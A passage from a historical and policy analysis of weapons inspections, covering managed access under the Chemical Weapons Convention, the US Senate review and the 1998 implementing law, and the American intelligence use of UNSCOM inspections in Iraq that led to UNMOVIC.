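B must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with A's suspicion. The Convention suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, and allows other methods. B could raise the sheet far enough to show the wheels and the empty floor between them, and let an inspector hold a chemical detector underneath. It could also drain a sample from one of the tanker lorries and have the team test it for listed chemicals.

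The inspectors find no trace of nerve agent and go home. They must report how much access B gave them and whether it was enough to do their job. B can ask the OPCW to remove confidential details from the draft report, but the OPCW decides. The inspectors must not look for unrelated information or keep any they happen to collect.

Managed access can protect the details of a programme much better than it can hide the programme's existence. B has probably protected the shape of the aircraft and the recipe for its coating. But the inspectors know that B has a secret aircraft, because they have seen its wheels, and A's observer may have learned how many people work at the site and how closely B guards it.

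### Does managed access protect enough?

The Senate committee examined this question before the ratification debate. It held a closed hearing in May 1994, sent the Clinton administration more than 130 written questions, and published its findings that September without the classified parts.

The committee was more worried about Russian inspectors than about the OPCW's. Under a separate 1990 agreement, the United States and Russia planned to watch each other destroy their chemical stockpiles. The committee presumed that a substantial proportion of the Russian inspectors and escorts would be intelligence officers. But it found that earlier arms control inspections did not appear to have caused any "serious compromises of classified information". Those included the INF missile inspections, so the finding gives some official support to the view that the escorts and fences used in those years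 had worked.

Chemical samples were the bigger concern. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had analysed mock inspections at chemical companies and sensitive government plants. In one experiment, samples collected only on the outside of a rocket propellant factory revealed classified ingredients, including the oxidisers and the additives that control how fast the propellant burns. Kathleen Bailey, a Livermore analyst who opposed ratification, concluded that a host could hardly ever detect or prevent illicit sampling.

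The administration replied that the Convention now let hosts protect such information, and that the remaining risk depended on how much effort the hosts made. But the committee noticed that, although a host can limit the analysis of samples from inside the perimeter, inspectors have an explicit right to take samples just outside it. The experiment at the propellant factory had used samples from outside. The committee therefore thought challenge inspections would probably give away some secrets, at least through monitoring at the perimeter.

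It nevertheless judged that the administration was taking all reasonable steps to protect classified information. But two years earlier, an interagency group had told the National Security Council that the United States could manage challenge inspections of sites unrelated to chemical weapons "only with great difficulty and security costs".

Another trial, in September 1990, tested the risk of industrial espionage with a mock inspection of a Monsanto herbicide plant at Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to find out as much as he could about its trade secrets. He worked out some proprietary details of the production process by looking around and reading plant records. The administration called the test unrealistic because he had two and a half days for spying, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues.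 That is a fair objection to using the result as a forecast, but it also suggests that close supervision protects a plant more than inspectors' good intentions do. Many companies had little experience of supervising foreign inspectors.

The Defense Department had been preparing its own sites for years. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which had escorted the Soviet missile inspectors, ran a readiness programme with a database of all government facilities and more than 11,000 defence contractors. When the OPCW names a site, the programme's staff can look up what the site has to protect and which perimeter would suit it best. Military teams then help the local commander prepare, and the agency's escorts check that the inspectors have brought only approved equipment. The inspectors may land as little as 12 hours after the notice, so the staff and military teams must do most of their work in advance.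 By 1994 the agency had spent nearly 5,000 working days on at least 118 exercises for the Convention and staged 35 full mock inspections.

Other companies had much less help. The Convention's monitoring reaches deeper into private business than any earlier treaty's, as Thakur notes in the introduction to a UN University book, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006). In 1994 the administration expected about 6,000 American chemical facilities to file simple declarations, but only 142 companies had sent anyone to that year's government seminars. The On-Site Inspection Agency had no authority to escort inspectors at companies without defence contracts. The committee asked Congress to change this and wanted the Commerce Department to build a database like the Pentagon's.

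Even a well-run inspection can be expensive. A site may have to stop secret work for several days, which could also delay any programme it supplies with parts. The committee saw at least a small risk that a single challenge inspection would cost a company or the Defense Department millions of dollars.

### What Congress added in 1998

In October 1998, three months before the UNSCOM revelations, Congress gave American sites further protection in the law implementing the Convention. The law's most far-reaching provision, now in the *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title of the U.S. Code, allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

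The 1998 provision is a national security exclusion, which goes further than managed access. The Senate committee had already read the Convention as allowing the United States to close off much or all of a facility. The administration had agreed that parts of some facilities were too secret for any foreign inspector, but it promised to close them only as a last resort and to offer other evidence that it was complying with the ban. Under the provision, the President need not offer anything, and a refusal need only be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. A President who used it to turn inspectors away entirely would probably break the Convention, which obliges hosts to give access inside the perimeter and does not let members opt out of its main articles. The US nuclear safeguards agreement contains a comparable exclusion, but the other parties accepted that one.

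Congress also prohibited sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. This addresses part of Bailey's warning, since a foreign laboratory could run any test without an American present. But the OPCW normally relies on approved laboratories in several countries, and under this rule it would have to analyse the samples at the site or elsewhere in the United States. An accuser might reasonably distrust a clean result from the suspect's own country. If other governments copied the rule, Washington would have the same reason to distrust clean results from countries it suspected.

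Under the same law, an FBI special agent accompanies the inspectors on each visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The President can object to an inspector he reasonably believes to be a risk to national security or the economy, and no court may review his decision. Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors may not look at research, patent, pricing or personnel data.

Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join the inspections. The 1994 draft of the law would have let American escorts report any unrelated offence they noticed, and the Senate committee had suggested that companies would cooperate more readily without that threat.

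If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant. It must show a judge probable cause, and the judge also receives the requesting country's evidence. In the hangar example, a few satellite pictures and a tip might not be enough. The Convention takes account of constitutional limits on searches, but the warrant requirement means that a foreign government may have to reveal some of its intelligence to get inspectors into a private American building.

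### Can a cheat hide behind it?

American intelligence agencies warned in 1994 that a determined cheat could defeat a challenge inspection by using the delays and the managed access rules. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made the milder claim that a cheat could keep inspectors from finding "definitive evidence", but only by abusing the rules.

The timetable supports the agencies' concern. B learns which site A suspects at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and need not record departing vehicles until 12 hours after they land. If B were really cheating, it would have a full day to drive nerve agent out of the hangar without leaving any record. The inspectors would then depend on B's own log for up to another day, until they reached the site. Moving a large stockpile in that time would be hard to hide from satellites, but moving a few drums would not. The Senate committee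 noted that 100 tons or less might be enough for a war against a neighbour, and that terrorists could do serious harm with a single ton.

Traces might remain in the building, but a study by Bailey and colleagues described how chemists could dilute them, mask them with other substances or wash them into something less suspicious. A cheat could also exploit the limit on sample analysis. The Convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including new ones, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains, but a test that reports only listed chemicals and their remains would miss a new agent. The Senate committee wanted inspectors to be able to identify and record unlisted chemicals too, with extraordinary precautions if the results were confidential. That would help to catch a cheat with a new agent but would also expose the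 recipe for B's coating, and no wording of the rule avoids this conflict entirely.

Defenders of managed access replied that inspectors do not need to find the weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, an American chemical weapons officer who had led an UNSCOM team in Iraq, argued that a trained inspector can tell "when something is not quite right". Iraq had had months to clean up its sites, but UNSCOM still discovered that the Iraqis had used a sugar factory in Mosul to hide machinery for making chemical bomb casings.

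American intelligence analysts drew the opposite lesson from the same inspections. UNSCOM's teams could photograph, sample and read whatever they wanted, yet the analysts did not expect them to ever establish how many chemical weapons Iraq had made. The Convention's inspectors would see less. Jansen's experience is good evidence that inspectors notice when a host is lying, but she gained it without shrouded equipment, locked rooms or limits on samples, and it is hard to say how well inspectors would notice lies under those restrictions.

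The duty to offer other proof matters more here than inspectors' instincts, because it can make a host's behaviour more informative than a simple choice between granting and refusing access. Many honest governments would refuse to show a foreigner their secret aircraft, so that refusal is weak evidence of cheating. But an honest government can usually offer something else, while a cheat may have nothing safe to offer. Suppose an inspector sees a 20 per cent chance that B is cheating, and that six in ten cheats but only one in ten honest hosts would reject every alternative. If B rejects them all, the inspector should raise that estimate to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and a clever cheat would weaken the test by offering alternatives that looked generous and revealed nothing.

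The administration did not promise that inspections would catch even an occasional cheat, and said that a violator was unlikely to let inspectors find a "smoking gun". It expected inspectors to report how far the host had cooperated, and other governments to draw their own conclusions. The committee was unsure whether the OPCW would pass on inspectors' warnings, since its officials might dismiss them as "alarmist reactions to difficult experiences". But it agreed that governments should not wait for conclusive proof before acting, because many people could die in the meantime.

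### No state has asked for one

As of July 2025, 28 years after the Convention came into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so nobody knows how managed access would work in a real one. The evidence for and against the technique comes from exercises, other treaties and argument.

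Suspicions of violations have been common. After a chemical attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined what such a request would involve and called it "uncharted territory". Masterson (2021), writing for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, urged governments to set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection. Members have instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. These mostly concern the use or threatened use of chemical weapons and do not require one government to demand entry to another's secret sites.

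The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. Only members can ask for one, as the Director-General reminded them in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The staff continue to train for challenge inspections, but many governments have not made even the basic arrangements. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

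Fear of reciprocity may be one reason the United States has never requested a challenge inspection. The Senate committee saw a "distinct possibility" that a country Washington challenged would retaliate by demanding an inspection in the United States, most likely at a military site or a major chemical plant. American diplomats would then be under pressure to cooperate, even if the demand were baseless. Managed access would limit what the inspectors saw, but a government that doubts whether shrouds and escorts would protect its secrets has reason to avoid provoking such an inspection.

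## How US intelligence used the UN inspections of Iraq

Iraq had almost none of the protections that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country under inspection. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council created UNSCOM to deal with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme.

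Iraq granted UNSCOM its rights in an exchange of letters that May, according to a United Nations summary. Inspectors could go to any site without notice, copy any record and send samples abroad. They could also bring in equipment without hindrance, install it for monitoring, and communicate freely by radio and satellite. Iraq at first rejected these terms. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), written by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that Iraq gave way under pressure that included an implied threat of renewed military action.

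Unlike host countries under the 1987 missile treaty, Iraq had no right to examine or delay the inspectors' equipment. This rule became important later.

### A borrowed inspectorate

UNSCOM spent between $25 million and $30 million a year in cash. Governments also lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on its teams. Many were inspectors seconded from national weapons laboratories for a few weeks.

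UNSCOM told its inspectors not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until mid-1997, told Lynch (1999) in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that they also signed a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their governments. But UNSCOM could not easily enforce these promises on people who would soon return to government jobs. Tucker thought national interests influenced many inspectors, if only unconsciously. The Pentagon paid Scott Ritter, who moved to UNSCOM in 1991 and became one of its chief inspectors. Russia sent a senior KGB officer, according to Time.

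UNSCOM also needed intelligence, because Iraq's first weapons declarations were incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies of them to about 60 governments, some of which identified sites that Iraq had left out. American officials showed satellite photographs to the chairman's office and to chief inspectors but did not let UNSCOM keep them. Instead, the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM told the Americans what to photograph and kept the film. By 1996 its own analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections.

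Governments that helped UNSCOM could learn something in return. Ritter disliked the CIA's analysis of the U-2 pictures and, with Ekeus's permission, took the pictures to Israel, where intelligence officers added what they knew about the buildings. Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter, pointed out in the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that this gave Israel access to American imagery.

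### Why UNSCOM began to eavesdrop

In the summer of 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into its Ministry of Agriculture. The team surrounded the building and waited for the Security Council to act. Ritter, who was there, told Frontline that the Council did nothing while a small demonstration grew into a crowd of thousands. The inspectors left after a man tried to stab one of them through a window. UNSCOM now had to find hidden weapons without being able to rely on the Council to get inspectors into sites.

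In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and revealed that Iraq had hidden far more than UNSCOM suspected. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard did the hiding. Both also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999).

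Collateral information was much harder to avoid when eavesdropping than when inspecting a missile plant, where staff could cover a machine with a sheet. If an officer radioed an order to clear some papers out of a palace by nine o'clock because Saddam would sleep there, an inspector who intercepted it to find the papers would also learn where to find Saddam. Ekeus recognised the problem and told Lippman and Gellman that he had briefed members of the Security Council about it in early 1997, when UNSCOM had been eavesdropping for about a year.

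### Four operations

Reporting from 1999 describes three separate eavesdropping operations and also mentions CIA officers who served on inspection teams. Many accounts describe only a single spying programme.

| Operation | Who at UNSCOM knew | Who controlled the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanners, 1996–97 | The chairman and the inspectors involved | UNSCOM, but foreign agencies decoded the tapes | US officials confirmed it |
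| Automated receivers, from March 1998 | The chairman, his deputy and a few others | The NSA | US officials confirmed it |
| Antennas in the camera relays, from 1996 | Apparently nobody in charge | US intelligence | Unnamed officials and secret documents |
| CIA officers on teams, from 1992 | Ekeus and Ritter, by Ritter's account | Unknown | Good for their presence, weak for a link to a coup |

### Scanners in backpacks

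Ritter suggested the first operation on a trip to Israel in 1995, and Ekeus approved it in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders around Iraq in backpacks. They worked out which frequencies the security forces used and then recorded transmissions from the office of Saddam's secretary, the Iraqi directorate that dealt with the inspectors, and the two units that guarded Saddam.

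The inspectors could also provoke the conversations they wanted to hear, a method Ritter called "Shake the Tree". His team arrived at a site without warning, a U-2 photographed any suspicious movements, and inspectors with scanners recorded the Iraqi radio traffic. UNSCOM then sent the tapes by hand to Israel, Britain or the United States, where intelligence agencies decoded and translated them. The transcripts included orders to hide material and warnings that inspectors were coming. They came too late to help the inspection under way, but UNSCOM learned from them how the Iraqis hid things.

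Ekeus and Ritter both told Lynch that UNSCOM had run this operation. Ritter added that if his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". That was a weak safeguard, because the foreign codebreakers had heard the tapes before Ritter's team read the transcripts, and throwing the information away would not have removed it from their files. None of the press accounts mentions a rule about what the three governments could keep.

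The evidence for the operation is strong because American officials confirmed it, but the accounts differ on some details. Lippman and Gellman and Time write that Israel supplied the scanners, while Lynch says the United States did and Frontline says the CIA did. Officials insisted to Lippman and Gellman that inspectors never heard Iraqi conversations as they happened, but Lynch's sources described inspectors in Baghdad listening in on radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Both accounts could be right if some of the traffic was not encrypted.

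### The NSA takes over

By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, feared for the inspectors' safety if the Iraqis searched one and found a recorder. British analysts were tired of working through thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of it useless, according to Time. The NSA offered automated receivers that nobody would have to carry.

Time reports that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad in March 1998 as members of UNSCOM and hid the receivers in ordinary-looking objects. The receivers tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. The signals then went by satellite to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation.

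Washington decided that within UNSCOM only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only parts. Some UNSCOM officials believed the NSA was also delaying material to conceal how good the system was. American officials eventually arranged for UNSCOM to inspect the raw intercepts at Fort Meade, but Lippman and Gellman point out that UNSCOM still could not know whether it was getting everything relevant to its work.

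Ritter said that the Americans took over because they wanted sole control, and that they pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw. He told Lynch that Washington had not given UNSCOM any briefings on the intercepts before he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. He had married a Russian, and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Ritter's complaint does not prove that UNSCOM received nothing, because Butler and Duelfer could have received material without his knowledge.

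Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that Britain withdrew its staff when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. UNSCOM then asked Australia for a specialist to operate the equipment, and he arrived in July. By early August the Australian was telling Ritter that he was handling a huge volume of data, heard nothing back about its value, and thought the operation went beyond UNSCOM's job. The story is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence that much more information went to the NSA than came back.

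The reports also conflict about who installed the system and how large it was. Vest and Madsen noted that the New York Times described one CIA officer and one device, the Wall Street Journal described one NSA device, and Time described several military intelligence agents planting bugs around Baghdad. It is also unclear when the eavesdropping ended. Time says the inspectors took the devices in their baggage when they left Iraq in December 1998, but Lippman and Gellman found indications that the monitoring had continued.

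### Antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM also used video cameras to watch Iraqi sites that might return to making banned weapons. The camera system dated from 1995 and had 30 cameras at seven sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). At first someone from UNSCOM had to drive out regularly to change the tapes and batteries. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live in Baghdad, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays.

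American technicians installed the relays in 1996. They hid antennas inside them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, citing the same report, said that the technicians were intelligence operatives and that at least two others who ran the camera system for UNSCOM worked for the CIA.

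UNSCOM's leaders had approved the scanners and knew about the NSA's receivers. Nobody told them about the antennas, according to the Post, and UNSCOM received none of the intelligence. The antennas picked up orders to ordinary infantry and armoured forces, which Iraq was allowed to have. Gellman compared the relays to a Trojan horse and said that most of what the Americans learned had nothing to do with banned weapons.

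The American government has not confirmed this operation, so the evidence for it, though substantial, is weaker than for the scanners and receivers. The Post relied on government employees and on "documents describing the classified operation", in a passage the Institute for Public Accuracy reproduces. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly. Ekeus, Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, all denied knowing about it. Ekeus later told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler was more guarded, saying it would have been wrong if it had happened.

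### CIA officers on the inspection teams

Ritter described the CIA's role on the inspection teams in his book *Endgame*. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) reported on the book before it was published. Ritter wrote that from the spring of 1992 a senior CIA officer, whom he called Moe Dobbs, helped him plan some of the largest inspections. Dobbs's men drove vehicles, organised supplies and ran communications.

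In June 1996, nine "CIA paramilitary covert operators" joined a team that tried to inspect Republican Guard compounds. The Iraqis kept the team out for several days. That month, Iraqi dissidents tried to overthrow Saddam and failed. Some of the plotters belonged to units that the team had been trying to inspect, and Ritter came to suspect that the CIA had arranged the timing.

Ritter told Frontline that Ekeus knew Dobbs worked for the CIA, though the two men did not talk about it. Ritter also said he once took his suspicions about another American activity to Duelfer, who told him to stop looking into it or risk trouble with the FBI. Nobody has published an account of what information, if any, the nine officers collected for the CIA.

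There is good evidence that American intelligence officers served on the inspection teams. Unnamed officials told the New York Times in January 1999 that American spies had worked undercover as inspectors and had gained "a protected presence inside Baghdad", according to a passage quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game*. Other officials insisted that no American on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the officers spied only for UNSCOM.

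The evidence that inspectors helped the plotters is much weaker, and Ritter himself wrote that there was "no proof of Dobbs' involvement". The same units came up twice, but this was no great coincidence, because soldiers close to Saddam were the best placed both to hide weapons for him and to overthrow him. Vest and Madsen cite a history by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn in which a CIA team in Jordan kept in touch with the plotters through a satellite device. The Iraqis had captured the device months earlier and used it to tell the CIA that they had arrested all its people. If the CIA ran the plot from Jordan, it needed the inspectors less. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters, but Ritter's suspicion is weak evidence for this.

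### The disclosures of early 1999

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in late 1997 it expelled the Americans among them on those grounds. Butler withdrew the rest, and the inspectors returned after Russia persuaded Iraq to take them all back. The Washington Post pieced together much of the eavesdropping story during 1998 but agreed that autumn to withhold details of the methods, after American officials said publishing them would harm national security. In December, UNSCOM's staff left Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

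On 6 January 1999 the Post quoted confidants of Annan as saying he had "convincing evidence" that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. Lynch's article in the Boston Globe the same day described the scanners and the American takeover. Annan's spokesman said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that the UN had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind". Annan had asked Butler about the allegations, and Butler had categorically denied them.

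*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes Butler repeating his denial in public: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." The President's spokesman, Joe Lockhart, refused to discuss intelligence but said that UNSCOM alone decided what to do with the information and support it received (White House, *Press Briefing by Joe Lockhart*, 1999). UNSCOM did decide how to use the transcripts that reached Butler, but Washington had decided which ones to send him.

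State Department spokesman James Rubin said that, as far as he knew, American officials and UNSCOM staff had never gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that this did not rule out an operation that began as a search for weapons and also produced information useful against Saddam. Other officials admitted that day that the United States had received such information, and called it a by-product.

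On 7 January the New York Times reported that officials had admitted that American spies had served on the inspection teams. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* reports that the Wall Street Journal described a device that sent the Iraqi leadership's encrypted messages to the NSA, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM. Annan's spokesman conceded that the new reports gave the allegations "more credence", but he said in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1999) that the UN "is not Scotland Yard" and had no means of investigating its members' intelligence agencies.

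By the next morning American officials had confirmed both the scanners and the NSA's receivers to Lippman and Gellman. They revealed many of the details they had asked the Post to keep secret, hoping to rebut the more serious charge that the United States had used UNSCOM as a tool to bring down Saddam. Until the day before, they had denied using any intelligence from UNSCOM's work for American purposes.

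American officials also attacked the people they suspected of leaking the story. Rubin blamed Annan's office. According to Time, the administration was convinced that Annan's senior staff wanted to discredit Butler and replace UNSCOM with something gentler. Annan's staff may have had that motive, but American officials' own admissions had already shown that much of the story was true.

On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term when his ended in June. Shenon's article about Ritter's book appeared on 23 February, and neither the CIA nor UNSCOM had any immediate comment. The Pentagon had just demanded to review the book before publication, and Ritter and his lawyer called the demand intimidation.

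The Post published its report on the hidden antennas on 2 March. David Leavy, a White House spokesman, told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find concealed weapons. He would not say whether it had told UNSCOM what it was doing. On 3 March Butler sounded less certain than he had in January. "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes? I don't know," he said, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy* (1999).

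### Did the inspections supply bombing targets?

The most damaging charge was that planners had used information from the inspections to choose targets for the bombing of December 1998. The defence analyst William Arkin examined the target list and corresponded with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, Arkin (1999) reported that 49 of the 100 targets belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks. Only 13 were connected to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Most of the rest were air defences.

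UNSCOM had prepared folders on individual buildings to plan its searches. According to Arkin, these became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. If so, the planners could benefit from UNSCOM even without the intercepts, because they had already learned from the inspectors' ordinary work which office was in which building. The same kind of leak occurs in the missile plant example, when country A's air force copies the site diagram.

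Ritter gave the example of a barracks in Tikrit. He told Frontline that the bombs hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and that only his inspection team could have known about those places. Butler strongly doubted that the Pentagon would have relied on a single source for something so serious, and he did not think Ritter could know. Ritter probably went too far in ruling out every other source, since a defector might have described the same rooms. But even if Butler was right, the Pentagon could have used UNSCOM's information alongside other intelligence.

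The choice of targets does not settle whether the operation was aimed at Saddam's regime. The Pentagon's page *Desert Fox* gives the official aim as hitting "military and security targets" that contributed to Iraq's ability to make, store and deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Special Security Organization hid weapons, so planners could target its barracks without aiming to overthrow Saddam. Arkin thought the real aim was to shake the regime, and quoted a senior official who described the message to Saddam as "we're inside your brain".

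American officials admitted to Time that the NSA's devices had recorded details about possible bombing targets. One senior intelligence official said the information had helped "only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq by many other means. Leavy said in March that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone towards "regime-change activities". That denial does not cover air strikes whose official purpose was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes, or the hidden antennas, if the Post was right that they were never meant to support UNSCOM.

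Inspections probably helped the planners to some extent, given Arkin's sources and the officials' concession. How much they helped is unknown, and no published evidence shows that anyone sent inspectors to a building to prepare an attack on it.

### How far the American defence holds

The administration argued that the UN had asked for this help. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 699 (1991)* had encouraged "maximum assistance, in cash and in kind" from all member states. Administration officials said UN resolutions explicitly called for intelligence, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. They also blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard both Saddam and the weapons. A senior spy suggested to Time that American agencies could not be expected to stop listening if they happened to overhear something else of interest.

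This is a good defence of the portable scanners, because UNSCOM had asked for help, its chairman had approved the operation, and the results came back to the inspectors. In the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999) of 6 January, Annan's own spokesman similarly said that Ritter's regular meetings with Israeli and American intelligence had not compromised UNSCOM's neutrality, because the Council had called on all members to assist UNSCOM. UNSCOM could still have asked the codebreakers to agree on what they would be allowed to keep.

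The defence is weaker for the NSA's receivers, because the invitation to help UNSCOM did not extend to taking over its data and returning only a selection. American officials had a real difficulty, because UNSCOM answered to a Security Council that included Russia and China. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official quoted in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999), said that secret intelligence would not work if it was open to all member states. But Israel also had secrets to protect, and it had given UNSCOM full transcripts. The NSA could have given full transcripts to Butler and Duelfer, whom it already trusted with part of the material.

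If the Post's account is accurate, neither argument excuses the antennas. UNSCOM had asked for a way to watch its cameras, and the Americans used the request to spy on Iraqi forces that had no known connection with banned weapons. David Kay, who led early inspections in Iraq, told Frontline that working with intelligence agencies had always been "a bargain with the devil". He said that the longer the arrangement lasted, the more the agencies would use their access for their own missions.

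The officials told Lippman and Gellman that the intelligence the United States kept had been of "scant value" in its campaign against the Iraqi government. They had an obvious reason to play down its value, though Saddam did remain in power.

Kay and other former colleagues blamed Ritter for damaging UNSCOM, and Kay thought Ritter's disclosures had effectively finished it. But Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and camera monitoring at the end of October, months before newspapers first reported the eavesdropping. Russia and China already wanted Butler gone. The disclosures made it harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue for its return, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC.

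## What replaced UNSCOM, and whether the new rules worked

The spying disclosures affected the rules for the next inspectorate more than Iraq's willingness to let inspectors in. Iraq had shut the inspectors out before any newspaper reported the eavesdropping. The Security Council then created UNMOVIC, with rules meant to prevent such spying, but Iraq kept inspectors out for almost three more years.

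### What the spying did to UNSCOM

In November 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, the Council condemned it unanimously. Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, said in *Personal remarks by the Chairman of the Iraqi panels* (1999) that this agreement was "certainly absent" after the American and British bombing in December. The main press reports of the spying began about three weeks after the bombing, when the Council had already split. China, France and Russia had become unhappy with the sanctions on Iraq, with UNSCOM and with American missile strikes, according to The New York Review of Books. The Arms Control Association reported that Iraq said after the bombing that it would discuss the return of monitors only once the sanctions had been lifted.

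Butler's departure also had several causes. Russia and China already wanted him gone before the disclosures. The bombing had followed his report on Iraq's failure to cooperate, so he looked like an accomplice to his critics. The spying affair made him harder to defend, but he might not have won another term even if it had never happened.

The affair mainly damaged trust in UNSCOM. Paul Hatt, a British defence official and former UNSCOM commissioner, thought it had achieved a great deal, but in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001) he called the spying allegations "a great destroyer of international confidence". The official British inquiry into the Iraq war found, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, that the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected the allegations that Western agencies had used it to spy. The spying did not cause the inspections to end,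 but it helped ensure that a different body would resume them.

### The Amorim panel and resolution 1284

At the end of January 1999 the Council asked Amorim to lead a panel on how to restart inspections. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, according to Springer. One was Charles Duelfer, Butler's deputy, whom Washington had allowed to see some of the NSA's intercepts. The panel met in late February and again in late March. Between the two sessions, the Washington Post published its story about the hidden antennas.

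The panel's report, attached to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (Amorim, 1999), found that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone and that inspectors could deal with the remaining questions under a stricter monitoring system. The panel wanted inspectors to keep all their rights, including access to any site at any time. In response to the spying, it proposed that the inspectorate have more staff on the UN's own payroll, buy equipment independently, and give governments no intelligence in return for their help.

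The panel could instead have proposed managed access, which would have protected Saddam's bedrooms from any inspector, honest or not. But Iraq had spent years hiding weapons records, and few members would have trusted it with the right to conceal things from inspectors. Hatt later suggested that managed access might be the best system, since even UNSCOM, which had the right to go anywhere, had been forced to accept special procedures for the most sensitive sites.

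Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999) noted that the panel left open whether UNSCOM or a new body should do the monitoring. The Council argued for almost nine months before passing resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, on 17 December 1999. The vote was 11 to none, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining.

The dispute was mostly about sanctions. The resolution removed the limit on Iraqi oil sales. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief* (1999), it also offered to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq first cooperated with the inspectors for 120 days. Any permanent member could veto an extension. Ekeus said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that France, Russia and China had "hardly any problem with the weapons part" but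 wanted clearer terms for lifting sanctions.

Iraq rejected the resolution because, according to the British inquiry, it offered no certain end to sanctions and Iraq apparently hoped they would erode anyway. If fear of spying had been Iraq's main objection, the promise of a reformed inspectorate should have made more difference.

Annan nominated Ekeus to run the new body, but the Council did not approve him. Ekeus himself could see an argument against having someone from UNSCOM run its replacement. The members settled on Hans Blix, another Swede, who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997.

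### Who the inspectors worked for

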